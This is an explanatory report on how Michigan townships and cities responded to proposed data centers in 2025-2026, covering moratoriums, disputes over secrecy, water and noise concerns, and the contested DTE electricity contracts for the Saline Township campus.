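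Refusing to supply city water would not stop every project. A developer who used a private well and avoided evaporative cooling, as in Saline Township, could build just outside Saline without the city's pipes. The council also cannot decide whether an investor-owned utility such as DTE supplies electricity to a site. But it can refuse to review a data center proposed inside the city, and the moratorium controls that review.

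## January and February 2026: Oneida and Solon Townships respond to interest in farmland

Unlike Northville and Saline, Oneida and Solon Townships have room for a hyperscale data center. Someone was already looking for land in each township, although neither had received an application.

### Oneida Township

Supervisor Rick Jones told FOX 47 News that the board "wanted to act right away" after a farmer reported an offer to buy land for a data center. The story did not identify the farmer or the company.

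The board took its first step on December 9, 2025, when it approved Treasurer Melissa Goschka's motion for the planning commission to begin work on a data center ordinance. She made the motion during members' comments at the end of a regular meeting, according to Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2025 12 09 Draft Regular Board Meeting updated* (2026). At a 36-minute meeting on the afternoon of December 30, the board discussed an attorney's opinion about data centers and approved Jones's motion to prepare a moratorium, according to Oneida Charter Township's *2025 12 30 Draft Regular Board Meeting* (2026).

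The board probably adopted the moratorium on January 13, 2026. FOX 47's story has no date, but Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 02 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) include no moratorium vote on February 10 and list only the January 13 minutes for approval. WKAR's February 27 list of active moratoriums omits Oneida, even though the station serves the Lansing area, so statewide counts from that winter may be too low.

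The unanimous vote halted permitting and approval of data centers for six months. Officials hoped to have a law in place by the end of that time. The planning commission already had its assignment, and by March it had received a draft, according to Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 03 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

Jones said data centers were "probably needed in this country" but would use so much energy and water that "you can't put them just anywhere." He wanted the new law to put them on industrial land rather than farmland and to regulate how they operate.

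That position is easier to defend in court than a ban, because an ordinance that allows data centers somewhere does not totally exclude them. But Oneida's approach will work only if its industrial district, unlike Saline Township's empty one, includes land that a data center could use.

### The search for a site in Solon Township

The Right Place is an economic development agency that has helped developers look for data center sites across West Michigan. It said in a statement that a few leading American technology companies had approached it about building in the region, including in Solon Township, according to FOX 17's *Developers eye Solon Township farmland for potential Data Center*. The companies were still doing "due diligence" and would eventually share more at public meetings. Elsewhere in the region, Microsoft had bought land in Gaines Township in 2024, and its proposal in Lowell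 Township was on hold after public opposition led the city of Lowell to withdraw from the process.

The Solon site is farmland just west of US-131, between 16 Mile and 17 Mile roads. It borders Cedarfield, a neighborhood for people 55 and older. The township told FOX 17 that most of the land was zoned agricultural/residential, so a developer would probably need the board to rezone it.

Residents usually described the site as 800 acres. According to Solon Township's minutes, one speaker at a planning commission hearing in June said that one family owned 775 acres, with 572 in Solon and 203 in neighboring Algoma Township, and that 110 acres were already in a light industrial district. If he was right, Solon's moratorium could not cover about a quarter of the land, because Algoma Township controls the zoning there.

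Another speaker at that hearing said that the Bugle, a local newspaper, broke the story on January 6, 2026, and that records requests showed The Right Place had approached leaders in Cedar Springs on October 24, 2024. Cedar Springs is a separate city, so this would not prove that Solon's officials knew then. But an early approach to the city would make sense, because Cedar Springs has the municipal water that the state's newer tax exemptions require.

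Supervisor Robert Ellick said in February that he had not heard of data centers until "last summer, sometime." A resident had read online that officials first heard about the Solon project in July. If both accounts are accurate, township officials knew of the interest for about half a year before the newspaper story.

### The first crowded meeting

Dozens of people came to the township board's meeting on January 12. Ellick told them the township had not received an application. Dermody Group was working with The Right Place to identify sites. Its representative, Rich Modliszewski, said the company had no plan to apply at that time and promised to hold educational meetings and answer questions "in due time," according to Solon Township's *January 12 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026).

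The minutes include no statement from the landowners, but Trustee Mark Hoskins said that the family that owned much of the site was going to sell. He asked whether residents wanted 700 homes there instead, and most of the crowd answered "Yes!" One woman objected that he was presenting too few options and suggested dividing up the land.

The answer suggests that many people there objected to a data center more than to development in general. But one neighbor told FOX 17 that he would probably move if either a data center or a housing development went in. Another neighbor welcomed the data center as progress and said her children's generation would need it.

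A resident announced at the meeting that she had started a Facebook page called Stop Solon Township Data Center, and an opposition group formed under that name. Another resident recommended "poison pills" to keep a data center out: a moratorium, a refusal to rezone and a limit on any one company's water use.

### From 90 days to six months

Solon Township's planning commission moved its January 28 meeting from the township hall to Frost Creek Church, and hundreds of people attended. FOX 17 reported that the meeting was on a Tuesday, but the township's *PC Minutes Jan 28th 2026* (2026) dates it to January 28, which was a Wednesday.

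The commission voted on the moratorium before hearing from the crowd. The chair, Rick Sevey, said 90 days would give members time to study data centers before an application arrived. Another member, Hal Babcock, wanted to ask municipalities that already had data centers about their experience. The township's attorney offered to bring a draft ordinance to the next month's meeting, so 90 days may have seemed long enough.

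After the vote, 45 people spoke for up to two minutes each. Most opposed a data center or raised concerns about water, noise, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. One speaker asked for a moratorium of nine to 12 months. She said the township had taken a year, and then another six months, to study lot sizes after a 2017 condominium proposal, and asked whether a hyperscale data center didn't need far more scrutiny. Another speaker, who also wanted more time, offered to help organize residents to research electricity, water and other subjects.

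At least one man supported the idea. He suggested putting the data center in the middle of the 800 acres and using the land around it for farming, wind turbines and solar power. He also pointed out that people who objected to data centers relied on them to stream movies.

When the township board considered the recommendation on February 9, Dorothy Willoughby moved to adopt a six-month moratorium instead of a 90-day one. Jon Stout seconded the motion, and all five members voted for it. Solon Township's *February 9 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026) give no reason for the longer period.

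The board doubled the period after hearing neighbors' concerns, according to FOX 17's *Solon Township approves 6-month moratorium on data center proposals* (2026). Nobody spoke before the vote that night, so the board must have heard those concerns at earlier meetings or in private conversations. Ellick and Hoskins had both been at the January 28 meeting, where residents called 90 days too short. Other townships' choices may also have influenced the board, since Howell, Pittsfield and Tyrone Townships had all adopted six months.

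Solon Township needed the extra time. A 90-day moratorium adopted on February 9 would have expired around May 10. On May 27 the planning commission was still preparing to schedule a public hearing on the fifth draft of its ordinance, according to the township's *PC Meeting Minutes May 27th 2026* (2026).

### Neutral officials and organized opponents

Ellick told the crowd on February 9, "I couldn't care less if I have a data center." He said that nobody on the board or the planning commission was receiving kickbacks, and he invited residents to meet with him. One resident defended the board, saying that in the past year it had dealt with serious noise violations, light pollution and soil contamination. In January, another resident had complained of getting only a "stone wall" from the board.

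Ellick's neutrality may have frustrated people who wanted an ally, but it had a practical advantage. If the board later rejected an application, the developer could use a supervisor's open hostility as evidence that the township had prejudged the case.

After the moratorium passed, Stop Solon Township Data Center planned to keep gathering signatures and handing out yard signs. A member told FOX 17 that many people in the community still did not know about the possible project, and that the group hoped to inspire opposition in other townships. Members of the group met with the township's data center subcommittee to discuss the draft ordinance. By July the clerk's office had received a petition from 569 Solon residents for a longer moratorium, according to Solon Township's *July 13 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026).

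One resident at the February meeting worried that people were making decisions and assumptions "based on what could be" when "we don't have a site plan." This was a fair criticism of some of the opponents' claims. On January 12, for instance, speakers' figures for a data center's water use ranged from 1.3 million to 7 million gallons a day. Actual use would depend on the project's size and cooling system, and nobody had proposed either. Sevey made a similar point on January 28, when he said the commission could not answer many of the residents' questions without an application or site plan.

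But the lack of a site plan is a weak argument against the moratorium, which did not settle whether the township would accept a data center. The resident's warning is a stronger argument against rejecting a project before anyone has seen it.

### The dispute over secrecy

By the June hearing, some residents believed that township officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, which would have barred them from sharing what a company told them. One speaker asked why they had signed if the project was so good for the township, and another called it "a huge betrayal of trust." Two speakers named Meta as the company behind the project, though a speaker on January 12 had expected Microsoft. Neither the minutes nor The Right Place's statement confirms the allegations about the agreements or Meta, and the minutes do not include a response from officials.

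The allegation about nondisclosure agreements is plausible because they are common, though that does not establish that anyone in Solon signed one. Officials in Howell Township signed them, The Livingston Post reported. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found them in at least 25 of 31 data center projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

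Companies say the agreements protect corporate secrets and let them negotiate freely. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center developer Applied Digital, said that plans for a new campus can be inside information about a publicly traded company, and that an agreement helps keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. He still wished he could do without them, because "it just feels sneaky to people."

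Critics answer that secrecy gives developers an advantage as they go from one community to the next looking for the best deal. Secrecy is not always necessary, either. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana, where a $10 billion data center is under construction, did not use nondisclosure agreements and posted the project's land, water and power agreements online. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thought a nondisclosure agreement made sense only if a company would be sharing proprietary information.

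In Solon, the lack of information caused trouble whether or not anyone had signed an agreement. One speaker on January 28 complained that people living within 300 feet of the site had not received letters. The township had no application to notify them about, but that did little to reassure people who had learned of the developers' interest from the news. Another speaker asked for a central place for updates and warned that secrecy was causing "ugly rumors," including one about compensation in the sale of the land.

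Residents were also suspicious of a plan to rezone land along 17 Mile Road. At the January 12 meeting, one asked whose idea it was. The minutes do not connect the rezoning to a data center, but the road runs along the north side of the area developers were considering. On July 13 the board voted 4 to 1 to postpone that rezoning and another along Algoma Avenue for 90 days, and sent both back to the planning commission.

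Economic development officials in the Lansing area later tried to avoid this kind of dispute. In October 2026 they announced a possible data center on 423 acres near Holt before deciding whether to develop it, and promised to be unusually open about it, according to House (2026) in *Amid furor over data center secrecy, Michigan developers try a new approach*.

Solon's board responded to the dispute on July 13 with a resolution opposing the use of nondisclosure agreements by the township's elected officials. Ellick, Willoughby, Hoskins and Stout voted for it, and A.J. Anielski voted against it. The minutes do not give a reason for Anielski's vote or show whether any official had already signed an agreement. The title refers only to elected officials, so the resolution may not cover appointed planning commissioners.

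## Residents' concerns about water and noise

Water and noise were among the main subjects at the Solon Township planning commission's public hearing on June 24, 2026. A woman feared that a data center would destroy the well that supplies her water, and a 15-year-old worried that the creek where he spends time could dry up. Another speaker said the land was next to a treatment lagoon contaminated with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and that a new well could spread them underground. Doug Schultz, board president of the Rogue River Watershed Partners, asked for protection for Duke, Cedar and Spring Creeks, three cold-water streams in the township, according to the township's minutes. Elsewhere in Michigan, officials worried more about the strain on municipal water and sewer systems.

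How well founded these fears are depends mostly on how the operator cools the computers.

### Two ways to cool a data center

In evaporative cooling, water absorbs heat inside the building and flows to a cooling tower, where fans blow air through it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and the cooled water that remains returns to the building. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water and replaces it with fresh water. About 80 to 85 percent of the water the system uses evaporates, and the rest usually goes to the sewer, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026).

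With closed-loop cooling, the operator fills the pipes once. The liquid picks up heat at the servers and carries it to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. A compressor moves the heat to outdoor coils, fans blow it into the air, and the cooled liquid returns to the servers. WPR reported that Microsoft described a system like this for its data centers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin.

Closed-loop cooling systems use less water than evaporative ones but more electricity. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and an evaporative system needs power only for pumps and fans. A closed loop doesn't use evaporation, so it needs compressors and extra fans to remove the heat. Closed-loop systems also currently cost more than evaporative ones, according to the University of Michigan guide.

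A 100-megawatt data center produces about 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. As a rough estimate from the same figure, removing all of that heat by evaporation would take more than 900,000 gallons of water a day. Cooling the 1,400-megawatt Saline Township campus this way would take about 13 million gallons a day. Actual use would be lower in cool weather, but the ban on evaporative cooling is probably the most valuable water protection in the township's consent judgment.

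### How much water Michigan projects expect to use

Jonathan Furman, a vice president at Related Digital, said the Saline Township campus would use 10,000 to 20,000 gallons of water a day, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers* gives much higher forecasts for two projects east of Saline.

| Project | Expected use, gallons a day | Number of people who use that much at home |
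|---|---|---|
| Saline Township campus | 10,000 to 20,000 | 100 to 200 |
| University of Michigan and Los Alamos, Ypsilanti Township | Up to 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Thor Equities, Augusta Township | 1 million | 10,000 |

The last column is based on an assumed 100 gallons per person a day, a little above the national average. At that rate, a data center using a million gallons a day would need more water than all the homes in Northville, Saline, Oneida Township or Solon Township.

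The Saline Township forecast is believable for a closed loop. The Sun Times News reported that the water would be for domestic use and that 450 people would work there in three shifts. The forecast allows about 44 gallons per worker, which is ample. Oracle (2025) compared the campus's annual water use to that of an average office building.

A data center's peak water use can be far higher than its average. Microsoft expected its Mount Pleasant data centers to use about 15,000 gallons on an average day but 468,000 on the hottest days, Urban Milwaukee reported. Residents also water their lawns on hot days, and streams run low, so a local government should ask for the peak figure as well as the average. It may have to insist, since the city of Racine, Wisconsin, released its projections for the project only after an environmental group sued.

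At Solon's meeting on January 12, speakers gave figures for water use as high as 7 million gallons a day. The Citizens Research Council found that, among data centers with fairly reliable reporting, xAI's Colossus near Memphis uses the most water, about 3 million gallons a day. A gigawatt campus with evaporative cooling could reach 7 million gallons, but a closed-loop campus would use far less.

### State rules on withdrawals

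Michigan regulates large withdrawals according to what the pumps could draw, even if the owner plans to use less. EGLE's *Part 327 water withdrawal permits and registration*, from the state environment department, sets out the main thresholds:

- **More than 100,000 gallons a day.** The owner must register the withdrawal before operating. This equals about 70 gallons a minute from all the pumps on the property combined.
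- **More than 2 million gallons a day.** The owner generally needs a permit. In areas where water is scarcer, the threshold is 1 million.

To register, an owner enters the plan into an online screening tool that predicts whether the pumping would harm nearby streams or rivers. If the plan passes, the owner can register immediately. If it fails, the owner can ask EGLE's staff for a closer review or hire a consultant to argue for it. Community water systems do not need this permit and go through a separate state program. Agreements among the Great Lakes states and provinces also require advance notice and a chance to comment for any new use that consumes more than 5 million gallons a day, according to the Great Lakes–St. Lawrence Regional Body.

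These rules address Schultz's concern about trout streams better than the woman's concern about her well. The tool checks for harm to streams and rivers, so a passing result does not show that a neighbor's well is safe. Saline Township's consent judgment partly fills this gap because it also makes the developer financially liable if nearby properties lose groundwater, according to the Citizens Research Council. In Solon, Joe Berlin, a retired engineer, proposed studying groundwater conditions before construction, monitoring them quarterly and posting real-time results online. Without the initial study, a homeowner whose well failed would have trouble showing that the data center was responsible.

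Researchers disagree about whether the state's rules are strong enough. The Citizens Research Council concluded that data centers generally do not threaten Michigan's water and that the state needs no new laws. Mike Shriberg, a Great Lakes policy expert, told Planet Detroit (2026) that Michigan lacks disclosure requirements, has inadequate permitting standards and manages groundwater separately from surface water. The Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, warned that states were trying to attract data centers without checking whether local aquifers and utilities could supply them, according to Bridge Michigan.

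Much of this disagreement is about scale. Michigan consumed about 165 billion gallons of water in 2024, so even a data center that consumed a billion gallons a year would add less than 1 percent. But a household depends on its own aquifer, and the Council agrees that a billion gallons a year could be a problem where farms have already depleted the groundwater. The Alliance proposes that developers disclose expected water use early, which would cost little and help in these cases.

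### The municipal water condition

The municipal water condition in the newer state tax exemption steers developers away from private wells. That may not protect the neighbors' wells, since a small city may pump from the same aquifer. The state's older exemption, for data centers that mainly rent space to other companies, has no water requirement, according to the University of Michigan guide.

The Saline Township campus could qualify for the newer exemption despite having its own well. Under a clause in the consent judgment that the Citizens Research Council calls "quirky," the township must accept the campus's water system as a municipal system if the state requires this for the exemption, and the developer will pay all the costs.

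Data centers that use municipal water put the burden on city systems. Before the Ypsilanti utility refused to supply data centers for a year, Ypsilanti Township's supervisor, Brenda Stumbo, warned that "two large data centers could take our capacity just like that." The utility's director estimated that its wastewater plant had 4 to 5 million gallons a day to spare, Michigan Public reported. The two projects in its service area might together use 1.5 million gallons a day, about a third of that spare capacity. With evaporative cooling, most of the water would evaporate before reaching the sewer, and the greater strain would be on the drinking water supply. Stumbo's warning therefore seems too strong for these two projects, but it could be right for two of the largest evaporative data centers, which use up to 5 million gallons a day each.

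The state environmental agency, EGLE, will deny a construction permit for a water treatment plant if the change would leave the system without enough capacity, according to the University of Michigan guide.

### Water used at power plants

Most of the water that data centers consume evaporates at the power plants that supply their electricity. In 2023, data centers nationwide consumed about 17 billion gallons directly and another 211 billion through the electricity they used, according to the University of Michigan guide.

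The Citizens Research Council calculated that Michigan power plants consume about 180 gallons of water for each megawatt-hour they generate. At that rate, generating electricity for the Saline Township campus would consume about 6 million gallons a day if the campus ran constantly at full power, at least 300 times its expected on-site use. The actual amount depends on which plants supply the campus, because wind and solar power use very little water.

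The Council also states that a one-gigawatt data center would raise Michigan's total water consumption by about 6 percent, which appears to be a mistake. Such a data center would account for 1.6 billion gallons a year, about 1 percent of the state's total and 7 percent of what its power plants consume.

This water use is unlikely to affect anyone's well in Solon or Oneida. The Michigan power plants that use the most water draw it from the Great Lakes, and power plants' water consumption has roughly halved since 2020 as coal plants have closed.

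Closed-loop cooling saves water even after counting the water used to generate the extra electricity it needs. If chillers added 20 megawatts to the demand of a 100-megawatt data center, power plants would consume about 86,000 more gallons a day. Evaporative cooling could use about 900,000 gallons on a hot day.

### Discharge and contamination

Operators add chemicals to cooling water to prevent corrosion and bacteria, and often do not disclose which ones. Evaporative systems regularly discharge some of this water. A data center that releases wastewater into a river or lake needs a permit, but one that uses a city sewer may not. EGLE's *FAQ* on data centers explains that the local treatment plant decides this case by case, and that a plant without an approved program for industrial wastewater may have to develop one. Developing a program could be a lot of work for a small city.

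Closed loops rarely discharge anything. Furman said each building in Saline Township would have storage tanks to catch leaks and that trucks would haul the liquid away. If the liquid contains glycol, an antifreeze, the operator may have to dispose of it as hazardous waste.

The Citizens Research Council found that harmful discharges from data centers "appear to be exceedingly rare." In one disputed case in Morrow County, Oregon, farm and food-processing wastewater had contaminated the groundwater with nitrates. Amazon's data centers used some of that groundwater for cooling, and evaporation concentrated the nitrates before the water went to a treatment plant. The Council blamed farming practices and the treatment plant's repeated violations for the underlying problem.

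The Solon speaker's concern about PFAS is plausible, because heavy pumping can pull contaminated groundwater toward a well, but only a site study could determine whether that would happen there. A closed-loop data center on city water would have little need for a large well. The same speaker worried that closed loops contain PFAS. Some refrigerants and specialized coolants are PFAS, so the township could reasonably require a list of the fluids on site.

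### Where the noise comes from

A data center's fans and chillers run day and night. Closed-loop cooling may add to the noise because it relies more on fans and compressors. A township that restricts water use therefore has more reason to regulate sound.

Backup generators are louder but rarely run. Operators typically test them one at a time for up to an hour a month, and run them all together only during an outage. Generators often come up at public meetings, but once a data center opens, most complaints are about its routine operation, according to the Citizens Research Council.

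Decibels measure sound on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two equal sources together are 3 decibels louder than one, and ten are 10 decibels louder.

Distance helps a great deal. In open air, the level drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. More exactly, the drop is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two distances. A bank of fans that measures 65 dBA at 100 feet would therefore produce:

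| Distance | One bank of fans | Two equal banks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 65 dBA | 68 dBA |
| 500 feet | 51 dBA | 54 dBA |
| 1,000 feet | 45 dBA | 48 dBA |

Walls and earth mounds can lower these levels further. But the formula is for a source that is small compared with its distance from the listener. Sound from a long row of fans fades more slowly near the building, and wind can carry it farther.

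The Saline Township campus will have 15 diesel generators with a combined output of about 40 megawatts, and its noise must stay within 55 decibels at the property line even when they are running. One study measured 85 dBA at 23 feet from a generator of about the same size. In open air, that would fall to 58 dBA at 500 feet, but 15 generators together would reach about 70 dBA at that distance. The developer will probably need enclosures or walls to meet the limit.

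Those figures also cast doubt on the Council's statement that a single generator is likely to be barely noticeable outside the fence. The generator could be quite noticeable if the fence is close and nothing blocks the sound.

### What a 55-decibel limit allows

Saline Summit reported that Saline Township's agreement promised noise "no louder than a household refrigerator." Refrigerators commonly produce around 40 dBA. The actual limit is considerably looser at 55 dBA, which the Citizens Research Council compares to a conversation about three feet away.

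In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended that noise average no more than 55 dBA over a day and night, with nighttime sound counted more heavily. A constant source would have to stay at or below 48.6 dBA to meet this recommendation, according to the *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026), which covers a project in Kentucky. A data center that produced a steady 55 dBA at its property line would therefore exceed the recommendation at a house there. Solon's proposed limit of 45 dBA would keep the noise below the recommended level.

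### Why dBA can miss a low hum

One Solon resident said that the township had decibel limits but none for "the low humming." The point was technically valid because the dBA scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, which people hear less well. The Citizens Research Council gives the example of a 60-decibel tone. At 1,000 hertz, a fairly high pitch, it registers as 60 dBA and would break most noise limits. At 30 hertz, a very deep hum, it registers as only 20 dBA.

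Most people could barely hear the deep tone in the example at that level, so the example does not prove that the tone is harmful. A hum is still a concern because low sounds pass through walls more easily than high ones, so it can stand out indoors, where the house blocks other noise. People also find a single dominant tone more annoying than a balanced mix of pitches, and a data center's tone may never stop. Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centers rarely violated noise ordinances, but that some neighbors still said the constant noise affected their well-being.

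Two more tests can detect this. The first compares the dBA reading with one in dBC, a scale that discounts low pitches much less. A gap of more than 10 decibels suggests that low-pitched sound may annoy people. The second lowers the limit when one tone stands out. Michigan's MPSC already does something similar for large solar, wind and battery projects, usually adding a 5-decibel penalty for such tones.

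### Dafter Township, Hamlin Township and Dowagiac

The clearest Michigan evidence about noise comes from cryptocurrency mines. In Dafter Township, in the Upper Peninsula, a company put six metal pods of computers across the street from a school, Lake Superior Academy. Soon after the mine opened, noise from its cooling fans exceeded 70 decibels on school property, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, according to Route Fifty's *A Bitcoin mine came to Michigan's Upper Peninsula* (2025). The school canceled outdoor recess, Bridge Michigan reported. It also put off building two classrooms for 40 new students, according to WCMU's *Bitcoin mining farm in eastern UP prompts school to pause expansion* (2025).

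Hamlin Township, in the same county as Oneida, ordered a Bitcoin mining trailer shut down after neighbors reported a high-pitched noise that lasted all day, according to WKAR's *Cease-and-desist issued to Bitcoin mining site in Eaton County over noise complaints* (2025).

In Dowagiac, a small city in southwest Michigan, people on Louise Avenue live across from a 30-megawatt data center that has mined cryptocurrency. Lindy Valenzuela told WXYZ that it sounded like a clogged vacuum cleaner running in the living room. In March 2026 the city adopted noise limits of 65 decibels by day and 55 at night. It later fined the owner, Hyperscale Data, which disputes the city's readings and methods.

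Valenzuela and a neighbor, John Valdes, sued Hyperscale Data's subsidiary in federal court on May 26. The *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026) alleges nuisance and negligence on behalf of residents within a mile. It claims the noise has lowered property values and made it hard to use yards or open windows. Its figure of 48 to 60 dBA for nearby communities comes from a general paper on data centers, so it is not evidence of the level on Louise Avenue. The one-mile boundary may also be hard to defend. A sound of 65 dBA at 500 feet would fall to about 45 at a mile, so people at the edge probably hear much less noise than the plaintiffs do.

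The lawyers also want measures to reduce the noise, according to ABC57's *Dowagiac residents seek class action over noise from hyperscale data center*. Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac residents hear update on class-action lawsuit against Hyperscale Data Inc* (2026) reported that by July the company had asked for more time to respond.

Hyperscale Data says it is replacing cryptocurrency mining with AI computing and robotics, which should make the site quieter. In July it said about half the mining equipment was already off and the rest would be off within three months. Its chief executive, William Horne, offered to buy the homes of Louise Avenue residents who remained unhappy. But the company plans to expand the site to 340 megawatts. If noise grew in proportion to power, the site would be about 10 decibels louder, though new equipment could change that.

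These cases show that computer cooling can seriously disturb neighbors, even at sites far smaller than a hyperscale campus. They are weaker evidence about purpose-built campuses, which could have better equipment and be farther from homes. Neighbors in Hamlin and Dowagiac described a high-pitched noise, which dBA limits measure well. The low hum is better documented in Virginia.

In Lyon Township, the developer Verrus said its data centers were designed to be quieter. Carmody reported in *Lyon Township residents skeptical about data center project in their community* that the township still wanted more information about sound and vibration in January 2026.

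### Health claims

Some of the health concerns have scientific support. Rick Neitzel, a professor of environmental health at the University of Michigan, told WXYZ that community noise "at high enough levels" is associated with high blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and depression. Much of the research on long-term exposure comes from people who live near highways and airports, where air pollution makes the effect of noise harder to isolate. The Citizens Research Council says the evidence that low-frequency noise causes disease is inconclusive.

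Other claims at Solon's June hearing went well beyond the evidence. One speaker talked of residents "dying of cancer" because of a data center, and another suggested that its noise could cause miscarriages. Neither offered evidence, and the research on noise does not establish either effect. A third linked the electromagnetic fields from power lines and substations to serious illness. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies magnetic fields of this kind as possibly carcinogenic because of limited evidence about childhood leukemia, but scientists have not established that the fields cause it. The fields also weaken quickly with distance.

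### The Citizens Research Council's advice on noise

The Citizens Research Council considers many fears about data centers overstated, but calls noise their most concerning negative effect. It advises local governments to require a sound study covering all frequencies while the developer is still designing the project, rather than rely on existing noise ordinances, which were mostly written for barking dogs and loud parties. It also advises them to approve the site only with the strictest noise limits that technical standards and current science can justify. After the data center opens, the Council recommends continued monitoring at nearby homes and other sensitive places.

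## Residents' concerns about electricity supply and bills

A data center's demand for electricity could affect the bills of all its utility's customers, even those several counties away. Residents of Solon Township raised the issue in January 2026, and thousands of people wrote or spoke to the Michigan Public Service Commission about the power supply for the Saline Township campus.

### How one customer changes other people's bills

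Some of a utility's costs, mainly fuel, depend on how much electricity its customers use, while its fixed costs, such as power plants, lines and substations, stay about the same. A large new customer pays part of the existing fixed costs, which reduces everyone else's share, but may also need new plants and lines.

DTE Energy's brochure *Protecting Customers, Powering the Future* compares sharing the cost of the electric grid to five friends renting a van for $100. If more friends join, each pays less. The comparison works only while the van has empty seats. If the newcomers need a second van, the original five save money only if the newcomers pay enough toward it.

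Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and a million identical customers, who each pay $1,000. Equipment to serve a new data center adds $100 million a year. This example leaves out the data center's fuel costs, which it pays itself.

| What happens | Data center pays per year | Each other customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes, and the utility builds nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
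| It runs as planned | $250 million | $850 |
| It uses little power but owes an 80 percent minimum | $200 million | $900 |
| Its rate is too low | $60 million | $1,040 |
| It closes and owes nothing | $0 | $1,100 |

The last row is an example of a stranded cost, the cost of equipment that a utility built for a customer who no longer pays for it. Minimum payments and exit fees reduce this risk.

In its application to the MPSC, DTE Electric (2025) estimated that the Saline Township campus would bear about 18 percent of the utility's total costs. Other customers would pay the remaining 82 percent of a larger total, so they would save money only if the total grew by less than about 22 percent. DTE expects the increase to be smaller than that.

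### The contracts for the Saline Township campus

DTE has about 16 gigawatts of generating capacity (Allnutt, 2026, *How data centers factor into DTE's 20-year power plan*). The 1.4-gigawatt Saline Township campus would use the equivalent of about 9 percent of that. It would be a larger share of DTE's existing peak demand, probably more than 10 percent, because utilities keep more capacity than their customers need at the busiest hour.

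On October 31, 2025, DTE asked the MPSC to approve two contracts with Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle. One covers the electricity supply. Under the other, Green Chile pays for batteries that match the campus's full demand, because DTE's existing plants could not meet that demand in every season.

DTE wanted approval without a contested case, a trial-like proceeding in which other parties can examine the evidence and question witnesses. Michigan law allows this if a change will not increase the cost of service to the utility's customers. Most major cases take about ten months, according to the Michigan Environmental Council, Natural Resources Defense Council, and Sierra Club's *Brief of Appellants* (2026). The MPSC decided this one in seven weeks, after an online public hearing and a letter of support from Governor Gretchen Whitmer.

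The commission approved the contracts on December 18. The supply contract lasts 19 years, compared with five for an ordinary large customer. Green Chile must pay for at least 80 percent of the power it has reserved, even if it uses none. If it ends the contract early, it owes up to ten years of those minimum payments.

The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) also describes two conditions that the commission added. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile. If a power shortage forces DTE to cut off customers, it must reduce or interrupt the campus's supply first. The second condition is a good answer to fears of blackouts, though it does not help when a storm brings down a local line.

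The minimum payment is about $230 million a year, or $2.3 billion over ten years, at the rates DTE charged when it applied. DTE expected to spend $300 million on a substation and $200 million on transmission lines, which would initially add about $65 million a year to its costs. The minimum payment would cover that and leave about $165 million a year for other costs, including any new renewable energy.

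This protects other customers well if the campus uses less power than planned. The greater danger is that Green Chile and Oracle stop paying. If DTE collected nothing from them and could pass on the $65 million to its 2.3 million customers, the cost would average about $28 a year per customer.

The batteries are a larger commitment. The first three projects cost $14.40 per kilowatt per month, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) approving them. If the rest cost the same, Green Chile would owe about $240 million a year for 15 years. The batteries would still be useful without the campus, so a default would not waste all of that money.

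### Nessel's challenge

Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents utility customers before the MPSC, asked for a rehearing in January 2026. In February she asked the commission to reopen the case, arguing that DTE had not fully accepted the conditions, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’ of DTE Data Center* (2026).

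The commission refused both requests on March 27. It found that Nessel and the other petitioners lacked standing and had not identified errors or new evidence that would justify a rehearing, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026). The environmental groups pointed out that they were not parties to the case only because the commission had decided it without a contested hearing.

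Nessel and the groups took the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals and filed their main briefs on August 6. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The groups also complain about secrecy, because DTE redacted much of the contracts and did not file the analysis behind its promised savings. Commission staff viewed the analysis on a read-only website, and the groups argue that staff could not check the formulas there. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said the commission had reviewed all the redacted material and made sure that other customers would not pay, according to Planet Detroit's *DTE data center contracts approved* (2025).

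Another complaint is based on DTE's own figures, under which other customers' delivery charges would rise by almost $40 million in the first year. DTE expects lower generation charges to more than offset this increase. But some customers, mostly businesses, buy their power from another supplier and pay DTE only for delivery, so they would pay more without getting the offsetting savings.

This may be the critics' best legal argument, because the law allows DTE to skip a hearing only if the cost of service will not increase. The commission relied on a 1997 court decision and reasoned that the contracts do not immediately change anyone's rates, even if they lead to a rate request later. The size of the promised savings matters more to an ordinary household, which pays DTE for both delivery and generation.

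The groups also doubt that the commission can enforce DTE's responsibility for unpaid costs. The commission's press release calls that responsibility a condition of approval, but the groups say the order itself only "cautions" DTE. If they are right, customers' protection depends partly on how a future commission interprets that wording.

Nessel wants the court to cancel the approval and order a contested case. That would come late for the Saline Township campus, which is already under construction. But in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026), she says the appeal is also about "every future data center case".

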